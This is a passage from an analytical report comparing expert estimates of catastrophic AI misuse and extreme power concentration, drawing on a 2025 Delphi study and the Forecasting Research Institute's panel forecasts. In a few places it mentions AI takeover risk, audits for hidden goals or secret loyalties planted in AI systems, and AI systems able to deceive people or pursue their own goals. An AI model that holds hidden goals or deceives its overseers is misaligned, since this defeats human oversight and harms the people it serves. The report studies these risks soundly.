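Hadshar also considers whether some concentration of power might be worth accepting. Besides making catastrophic misuse less likely, it might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because a developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If a single country held all the power, war between great powers would end.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce these risks without a dictatorship. The struggle to become the only developer could itself be dangerous, because rivals who feared losing everything might take reckless chances. Some measures also help with several risks at once. For example, an audit for hidden goals in an AI system could find goals planted by a person as well as those that arose by accident.

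Even after these replies, 80,000 Hours thinks the overall effect of concentrated power on other AI risks is unclear. The answer depends partly on numbers that neither Hadshar nor Davidson supplies. Suppose that restricting access to powerful models cut the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 1% but raised the risk of extreme power concentration from 2% to 5%. If the two outcomes were equally bad and never happened together, the total risk would rise from 5% to 6%. If the risk of power concentration rose only to 3%, the total would fall to 4%.

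Davidson told AXRP that a single national AI project could reduce the risk of a coup if its designers built in strong checks, because companies and the president currently face so few constraints. He would still prefer several regulated projects. Hadshar is sceptical of a single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and worries about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She is more enthusiastic about an international body that hires several competing developers.

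Measures against power grabs can fail in a similar way, by moving power from one group to another. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but may make it easier for officials to stage one. Even audits for secret loyalties could do harm, by exposing a hidden control that a company might have planned to use to stop a government from misusing its AI. Publicity about the danger could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before somebody else does.

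The profile's remaining objection, which concerns probability, is that power might stay widely distributed even if nobody made a special effort to spread it. AI may never become capable enough, automated research may not give any company a lasting lead, and ordinary laws may be enough to spread the gains. 80,000 Hours accepts that all of these are possible but still considers the risk high enough to be very concerning. A reader who thinks AI progress will soon slow down has a good reason to disagree.

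## The 2025 Delphi study that rated both risks

Davidson estimated the chance of a coup and Clare the chance of a permanent dictatorship, but neither gave a comparable figure for catastrophic misuse. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts about both risks in one Delphi study, published in June 2026. On average, the experts gave a 21.0% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued, and an 18.0% chance that "power centralization" would.

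The gap is too small to show which danger is greater. The two categories also differ a good deal from catastrophic misuse and extreme power concentration. In either category, a large enough financial loss could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### The experts and the three rounds

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The 272 who took part came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel, roughly 40%, seem to have come through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The Commonwealth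 Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the analysis.

The experts used a list of 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 80 in power centralization. The number of final ratings may be lower, because 58 experts did not complete all three rounds. If they dropped out evenly across subjects, about 66 experts gave final ratings for weapons and cyberattacks and about 63 for power centralization.

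The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the team showed the experts charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries. Saeri and colleagues' published examples suggest that feedback on severity came only in the third round, so experts may have had just one chance to revise those estimates. The form already contained their earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

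The team averaged the answers on severity and did not try to bring the experts to a consensus. It did set a threshold for agreement on some other questions, such as who is responsible for each risk.

### How an expert spread 100 points

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed by late 2030. The scale describes every level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, privacy and civil rights. The table shows the descriptions for three of these kinds of harm and an invented expert's answer for weapons and cyberattacks.

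| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | 5 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | 15 |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | 30 |
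| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | 30 |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" | 20 |

This expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. The average level of severity is:

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by this average, which separates them poorly. The top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, tied with weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49, but its chance of catastrophe was 16.6%, more than four percentage points below that of weapons and cyberattacks.

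Experts rated each risk on the scale twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no further measures aimed at AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The estimates for the two risks

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed expertise | 84 | 80 |
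| Average severity, business as usual | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% interval for that chance | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Share of experts naming it a top-three concern | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new panel of the same size at random from the real one, so that some experts appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the new average. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages, so it measures how much the average depends on which experts happened to take part. It does not account for the possibility that the whole panel is mistaken or that worried people were more likely to sign up.

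The two intervals overlap over most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation shows how uncertain this one is. Judging from their widths, each average has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the two groups of raters were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would be about:

3.0 ± 1.96 × √(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 3 ± 9 points

On these figures, a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could be anywhere from 6 points less likely to 12 points more likely than one from power centralization. Some experts probably rated both risks, and if their two answers were positively correlated, the true interval is narrower. But the correlation would have to be very strong for a three-point gap to be distinguishable from chance. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check how the people who rated both risks compared them.

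That check would also deal with another problem. Weapons specialists rated weapons, and specialists in power centralization rated power centralization. If one group is more alarmed by AI in general, or more inclined to see its own field as dangerous, the gap could come from differences between the raters rather than between the risks.

The question about top concerns avoids this, because everyone could choose up to three of all 24 risks. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the experts, and both were chosen by about twice that share. The difference between them amounts to nine people if all 272 answered. However, the experts were choosing the risks they were most concerned would cause harm, and the question did not mention catastrophe. Their answers also did not closely follow the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth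 among their concerns but twentieth in average severity.

A reader can also use the intervals to estimate how much individual experts disagreed. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical answer lies from the average:

3.2 × √84 ≈ 29 points

With only 66 raters, the standard deviation would be 26 points. An expert cannot be more than 21 points below an average of 21%, so a spread this wide means that some experts were far above it. For example, if four in five experts said 8% and the fifth said 73%, the average would be 21%, the standard deviation 26 points, and the median 8%. The spread for power centralization is about the same. The team reports averages for the chance of catastrophe, so the median expert may have been much less worried than those figures suggest.

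Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the top level. They say disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record to start from, including power centralization and dangerous capabilities. Cybercrime, by contrast, has a record that can partly anchor an estimate.

### How much mitigation would help

With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by about 39% for power centralization. One expert still called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse a self-reinforcing advantage.

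The panel's numbers give this comment little support. Saeri and colleagues round the figures for the mitigation scenario to whole numbers, so 12% could be 11.5% to 12.5%, and 11% could be 10.5% to 11.5%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore have fallen by 40% to 45%, and the estimate for power centralization by 36% to 42%, so the two may have fallen by the same proportion. Even after mitigation, experts rated weapons and cyberattacks at least as high as power centralization, and they also gave environmental harm 12%.

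Both risks look persistent compared with competitive dynamics, where the chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7%. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from such differences. Experts may have thought that some risks were easier to reduce, or that work to reduce them had already begun. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall.

It is also unclear what the experts were assuming. The team kept its description of the mitigations short because it feared a precise budget would sway the answers, and it accepts that experts may have imagined different policies. One rater of power centralization assumed the measures would address safety but not competition. Another thought only regulation on an unprecedented scale could undo the dominance of the largest technology companies. For cyberattacks, one expert imagined that attackers and defenders would both have powerful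 AI. This expert expected huge attacks to still succeed, but thought people would get better at detecting them and rebuilding, as they do in earthquake zones.

Experts rated each risk separately, so the study did not test whether a measure against misuse makes power concentration worse. For example, an expert on weapons could assume that a few companies would keep their best models to themselves, while an expert on power concentration could assume that governments would break those companies up. Each expert would then give a lower estimate, even though no government could easily carry out both policies.

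The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for almost all 24 risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores for most risks. Relying on these organisations is a natural choice against terrorists, but it is a problem for preventing power centralization because they may gain from it.

### What falls into each category

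The full name of the misuse category is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, malware, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Saeri's team notes that it ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals who misuse an ordinary AI tool. The category would therefore include both a war between two states that use autonomous weapons and a terrorist's virus. It might also include a coup in which a president uses a robot army against parliament, even though that is a power grab too.

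The experts' comments suggest that many of them were thinking mainly of cyber risks. Saeri and colleagues publish a few comments on each risk, chosen partly to represent views that several experts shared. All five comments on this category discuss cyberattacks, cybercrime or the security of AI systems, and only one mentions biological or chemical tools, in passing. Quoting the 21.0% as the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would therefore be a mistake.

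The other category is called "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its description begins with AI concentrating "power and resources within certain entities or groups", which fits extreme power concentration well. But it then adds that this leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. It does not mention coups or dictators, or specify how small the group must be or whether anyone can still restrain it.

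The published comments on this risk are mostly about wealth. One expert points out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares, make up 38% of its value. Another fears that AI companies will buy up housing and other assets until ordinary people can't afford them, and a third worries about poor countries falling behind. A fourth justifies points on level 4 by the money investors would lose if large companies drove new AI laboratories out of business. None of the five comments describes anyone seizing a government, and only the fifth comes close to unchecked political power. In its scenario, three corporations hold most of the world's important data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

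Surveillance itself is in a separate category with disinformation, censorship and propaganda, and 22.1% of experts named that category a top concern. Some comments in it describe something closer to extreme power concentration than most comments on power centralization do. One expert says that whoever controlled such tools could steer the thoughts and feelings of much of a country and so gain voting power in a democracy. Another worries about surveillance of US civil servants.

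A fourth category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", overlaps with misuse. It covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or break into computers, whether the harm comes from malicious users, the AI's own goals or a malfunction. Experts gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The team classifies a harm under weapons if it requires a person to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also happen without such a person. But the team acknowledges that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon could plausibly fit both, so adding 21.0% and 21.5% would count many of the same catastrophes twice.

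The dangerous capabilities category can also overlap with power concentration. It includes skill at political strategy, and in its summary of the study, the business school MIT Sloan lists "centralizing power" among the ways advanced capabilities could cause mass harm.

Which danger appears to worry the experts more depends on how a reader groups the categories. Between 23.5% and 45.6% of the experts named power centralization, the surveillance category, or both among their top concerns. The exact share depends on how many chose both. For weapons, dangerous capabilities, or both, the range is 26.8% to 48.4%, which largely overlaps the first.

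### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale rates a power grab in one country as less than catastrophic. In the democratic norms category, an authoritarian takeover is level 4, the same as an AI-enabled attack that kills up to a million people. Level 5 requires a global collapse of democracy or locked-in authoritarian rule, and the wording leaves unclear whether the lock-in must also be global. But the privacy category puts a "total surveillance state" at level 5, so an expert could rate the same national dictatorship level 4 under democratic norms and level 5 under privacy.

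Most of the 18.0% for power centralization seems unlikely to represent a worldwide dictatorship by 2030, since Davidson gave only a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over thirty years. Many panelists probably had other level 5 harms in mind, such as financial losses, though the panel may instead have been far more worried than Davidson.

A loss of $100 billion is enough for level 5, and experts disagreed about how to count it. One expert who rated weapons and cyberattacks wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the catastrophic level of "$20b per year". That rate comes to $100 billion over five years, so this expert seems to have added up all the damage from the period. Counted that way, ordinary cybercrime makes a catastrophe practically certain. An expert who counted only a single attack of that size would give a much lower probability, even while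 expecting the same events.

The threshold was originally $10 billion. During a trial with six experts, the team learned that this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the bottom of level 5 to $100 billion but didn't change level 4, so a loss of $50 billion, for example, has no level.

For power centralization, it isn't clear what counts as a loss. Commenting on the separate category for inequality and unemployment, one expert noted that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would be a catastrophe on this scale even if society as a whole were flourishing. The same difficulty arises when AI moves business from thousands of companies to three, because the scale doesn't specify whether to subtract the three companies' gains from the others' losses.

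Saeri and colleagues discuss several of these weaknesses themselves. They say experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps the easiest to quantify. They also suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case a scale that treats the two numbers alike underweights lock-in. And they think people can more easily picture a catastrophe from security risks than from gradual social and economic change. If so, the experts may have underestimated power centralization relative to weapons and cyberattacks, and a bias of only a few points would be enough to reverse their order.

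### Whether the experts overestimated the risks

The estimates are high for both dangers. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri's team warns readers not to draw this conclusion, because it did not ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single event could also count under several risks. Still, anyone who thinks 85% is far too high has to assume a great deal of overlap or doubt some of the individual figures.

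Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that experts in other studies have given much higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters have. The team also acknowledges that having experts rate only their own subjects may have raised the estimates, on top of any bias from people worried about AI being more likely to sign up. The team chose specialists anyway because they thought generalist forecasters would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

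The study defends its estimates as "broadly consistent" with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That standard is loose. An estimate of 21.0% would meet it even if the right answer were 2.1%, and the gap between the estimates for the two risks is far smaller than that. The Metaculus forecast it cites also covers a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That is a thousandth of the deaths required for level 5 but twice the financial damage.

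Participants in the forecasting tournaments gave AI catastrophes a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were estimating the chance of about 800 million deaths, not one million, and financial losses did not count. These definitions explain at least part of the difference between their estimates and the Delphi study's. Nobody has asked the two groups the same question, so it is impossible to say how much.

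MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, claims more than the data support when it says that most established risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper makes a similar claim, citing guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. Dam engineers can check their estimates against a long record of dam failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

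## The 2026 expert panel forecasts of AI catastrophe and authoritarian backsliding

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study had no record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to try to build such a record for AI experts. The panel's members forecast AI's progress and effects in repeated surveys, called waves, and FRI can later check most of their forecasts.

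In FRI's ninth survey wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040, assuming rapid AI progress in both cases. The second event is much less extreme than the first. Neither forecast is specific to catastrophic misuse or extreme power concentration.

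### The panel and its scenarios

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced LEAP in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population, and 60 superforecasters from earlier geopolitical tournaments, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

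Experts' forecasts differed little by profession in the first three waves. FRI found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of its comparisons between expert groups, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Those comparisons covered AI progress, so the groups could still differ on risk.

FRI often asks panellists to assume a particular pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The moderate one falls in between. All three describe what AI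 can do at a reasonable cost, regardless of how widely people use it. FRI's summary of the ninth wave describes the slow scenario as AI that assists human workers, and the rapid one as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

### How much of the forecast harm is misuse

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For experts, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

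Fifty deaths is a low threshold, which a single airliner crash could meet. On Saeri and colleagues' five-level scale, fifty deaths would count as level 3, but $100 billion in damage would be level 5.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, and transport accidents and "deliberate human weaponization of AI" ranked lower. Misuse may be a larger cause than this ranking suggests, because people also launch cyberattacks and use military systems deliberately.

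FRI reports the order of the causes but not their shares, so the 62% cannot be divided between misuse and accidents. For example, a forecaster might give infrastructure errors and cyberattacks a 30% share each, military systems 20%, and weaponization and the remaining cause 10% each. If only weaponization counts as misuse, the chance of a misuse event is 0.1 × 62%, or about 6%. If cyberattacks and military systems also count, it is 0.6 × 62%, or about 37%. The higher figure assumes that a person is behind every cyberattack.

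The order could also be quite different for larger disasters. A faulty control system could easily kill fifty people but would be unlikely to kill hundreds of millions, whereas an engineered pathogen might.

### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

FRI also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, the threshold it used in its 2022 tournament. The experts' medians were as follows.

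| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for the 2050 and 2100 forecasts, but the 2030 forecast rises more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

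Without any assumption about the pace of progress, the experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. These figures give a rough idea of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, then for 2050:

2% = *p* × 5% + (1 − *p*) × 1%, so *p* = 25%

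The 2030 figures give 24%. Allowing for moderate progress would lower *p* if moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress. The calculation is only a rough check because it treats three medians as one person's opinions, but it suggests that the experts considered the rapid scenario unlikely. Quoting their 5% without its condition would overstate their forecast by a factor of 2.5.

None of these figures separates misuse from other causes. FRI calls the event both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", and a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help fits the second description better than the first. The panellists disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main dangers unrelated to AI as substantial risks.

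This disagreement affects how much of the total risk the panellists attributed to AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. FRI calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent, which avoids the errors of dividing one median by another. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. A panellist who thinks AI will play some part in every future pandemic could give a high share without expecting more pandemics.

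Forecasts of this kind may also lack a sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, unlike most quantitative forecasts, these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method. Narayanan does not extend this objection to forecasting in general, and he advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Their criticism is about existential risk, but it also applies to much of the catastrophe question, since no AI catastrophe on that scale has happened.

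### Cybercrime and restrictions on new models

The wave's clearest forecast of misuse concerns ordinary cybercrime. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario. Many panellists named deception, including deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main cause. These totals combine many separate crimes, so even $93 billion would not mean that a catastrophic attack had happened.

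FRI also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Such a restriction might keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists but leave those capabilities with a company and a government. Panellists who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous level. Those who expected a late restriction thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary.

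Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count the order because Anthropic had already released both models.

### The forecast of democratic backsliding

For its question on authoritarian rule, FRI used the Democracy Index, an annual ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU). Panellists forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the index would class as authoritarian. The count is now two, China and Russia. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. FRI calls these the eight largest democracies, meaning the largest by economic output.

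The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the count to stay at about two through 2040 when they made no assumption about AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Panellists who forecast higher counts argued that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

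FRI probably fixed the 25% in advance and asked the experts for the count that had that chance of being reached, to which they answered four. It writes of people "assigning higher counts", and it reports the cybercrime forecast in the same way, as a one-in-four chance of exceeding a certain amount. This suggests that each panellist gave a range of counts, including one with a 25% chance of being reached and another with a 5% chance.

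A range is less precise when the answers are whole numbers. For example, a forecaster might give a 58% chance to three or fewer authoritarian countries, 34% to exactly four and 8% to five or more. The forecaster's 75th percentile would be four and their 95th percentile five, the same as the median expert's, even though they give a 42% chance to four or more.

Taken at face value, the two percentages imply a considerable risk for each country. If each of the eight democracies independently had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least two would do so is:

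1 − 0.88⁸ − 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ ≈ 25%

The chance of at least three would be about 6%, close to the experts' 5%, and the chance of at least one about 64%. In reality, the countries are not equally stable, and the same technology or political movement could undermine several at once.

FRI's summary compares the 25% with the forecast that makes no assumption about progress. It gives no count for slow progress and no superforecaster count for rapid progress. It also compares a probability with a median count. A forecaster could give a median of two and still assign a 40% chance to three or more, so the summary does not show how much rapid progress raises the risk. If the chance of rapid progress is about 25%, the rapid scenario contributes about 6 percentage points to the overall probability that two of these democracies fall.

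### What the index measures

Each year the EIU gives 167 countries a democracy score out of 10. Our World in Data lists the five parts of the score: electoral pluralism, civil liberties, political participation, democratic culture and the functioning of government. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) explains that countries above 8 are full democracies and those between 6 and 8 are flawed democracies. Countries between 4 and 6 are "hybrid regimes", and only those below 4 are authoritarian.

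A large democracy would have to deteriorate a great deal to fall below 4. The United States scored 7.65 in 2025, down from 7.85 the year before, according to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration*. If it lost another 0.2 points every year, it would still score about 4.65 in 2040, making it a hybrid regime. France would have further to fall, because the EIU moved it back up to full democracy in 2025. Only Angola joined the authoritarian group that year, according to the EIU's press release, *EIU Democracy Index 2025* (WBOC). The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes both full democracies and authoritarian states as extremely stable.

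Forecasters can still miss a sudden decline. On *Democracy in Kyrgyzstan* (nagolinc, 2020), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, they expected the country to score 4.37 on the same index, making it a hybrid regime, but the EIU gave it 3.62. Kyrgyzstan was already near the boundary, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters might miss a decline in the eight large democracies. On another Metaculus question, the median of 94 forecasts for the United States in 2026 was 7.33, which would continue its decline but leave it far above 4. Neither question mentions AI.

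The EIU saw democracy stabilise in 2025, but Freedom House reported a twentieth consecutive year of declining freedom, according to Democracy Without Borders. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute counted the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy among the countries that had newly begun to move away from democracy, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* (2026). All three remain democracies, and all three are among the eight countries in FRI's question. A forecaster who expected such declines to continue could predict more authoritarian countries by 2040 without expecting AI to contribute.

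### Why the gap between scenarios may not be AI's effect

FRI says its scenarios "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress. The qualification is important because someone told to assume rapid progress will also change their mind about other features of the world in which it happens, so their conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of rapid progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this known problem.

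For example, an arms race between the United States and China could speed up AI research and also give governments an excuse to suppress opposition. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race. With a race, the chance of rapid progress is 50% and the chance that two democracies fall is 30%. Without one, these chances are 10% and 5%. Suppose also that AI has no effect of its own on democracy. A forecaster using these numbers would still give about a 26% chance that the democracies fall if progress is rapid, and about 14% if it isn't, because a race is more likely in the cases where progress is rapid.

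Hidden causes can also make AI look less dangerous than it is. If stable, well-governed countries make faster progress, the rapid scenario will contain more of the countries best able to resist its dangers.

The panellists reasoned in the same way about cybercrime. The median expert expected losses of $31 billion in 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and $25 billion if it is slow. AI systems built in 2030 cannot cause losses in 2026, so panellists must have inferred something about 2026 from the scenario, perhaps that AI was already improving faster than they had thought.

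### Why backsliding falls short of extreme power concentration

Regimes that the EIU classifies as authoritarian already govern 39.2% of the world's population, so if living under one were enough for extreme power concentration, much of humanity would already be living under it. A government can score below 4 while its ruler still depends on generals, party officials and foreign trade. It could also lose power after a few years, since FRI asked about a country's status by 2040, not whether that status would be locked in. Four authoritarian governments could be rivals that keep one another from dominating the world.

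The question also leaves out some of the cases that most worry researchers who study power concentration. An AI-enabled coup in the United States alone, the event behind Davidson's 10% estimate, would raise the count from two to three, but the 25% forecast covers only counts of four or more. A company could gain more power than any elected government while elections continued and the country's score stayed above 4. One of the eight countries could use AI to dominate the rest of the world while remaining democratic at home.

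On the other hand, any slide into authoritarian rule counts, whatever its cause. A military coup in India and a constitutional crisis in Italy would bring the total to four even if AI played no part in either. The 25% could therefore be higher or lower than the same experts' probability of extreme power concentration in the rapid scenario. The question still covers some of the dystopian outcomes that FRI excluded from its earlier work, because a country can count as authoritarian without anyone dying.

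### The dispute over the rapid scenario

In the panel's first wave, FRI asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI's progress. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. FRI first reported the 23% as the probability that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. After Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake, the blogger titotal showed why a predicted share of votes is not a probability in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

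An example adapted from titotal's makes the difference clear. A panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Reading her 36% as a probability would overstate her belief in rapid progress by more than half. Another panellist might answer 36% because he thinks the others will choose almost at random. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the answers probably mix probabilities with predicted shares.

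FRI corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, saying that predictions of a vote can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger of FRI said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

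The error does not affect the ninth wave's main results, because FRI asked panellists how likely a catastrophe was, or how many countries would be authoritarian, rather than how other panellists would vote. But converting these conditional forecasts into overall probabilities requires the chance of rapid progress, and the 23% from 2025 is not a reliable measure of it. The 25% calculated from the catastrophe forecasts happens to be close, but it has its own weaknesses.

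Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario, with its household robots, contained too much progress to serve as a baseline. One of FRI's researchers replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If that scenario includes a good deal of progress, the ninth wave's gap between 1% and 5% understates how much risk the experts would attribute to rapid progress compared with none. Panellists may also give different answers only because they imagine different worlds when they read "slow".

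### Forecasts after the ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. In September 2026 it launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a dashboard on which several AI models forecast risks every week. The models search the web, read sources and give short reasons for their probabilities. AIRO lists forecasts of AI catastrophes, biological and cyber risks and other AI-related harms, but does not mention authoritarian rule.

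AIRO also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Astral Codex Ten described an FRI test from about a year earlier in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten expected the models to improve gradually, but thought they were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

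## How far the estimates can be compared and what they rest on

Most estimates of catastrophic misuse and extreme power concentration differ in too many ways to show which danger is greater. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison. Its estimates are 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for power centralization, but a longer time horizon or a slightly more pessimistic view of lock-in could reverse the order.

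### The main estimates side by side

AI Impacts' concern ratings are missing from the table because they are not probabilities.

| Estimate | Outcome | Severity threshold | Time horizon | Condition | Must AI be a cause? | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008): 30% | Engineered pandemic | 1 million deaths | Before 2100 | None | No | Conference participants (median) |
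| Ord (2020): 1 in 30 | Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | None | No | One philosopher |
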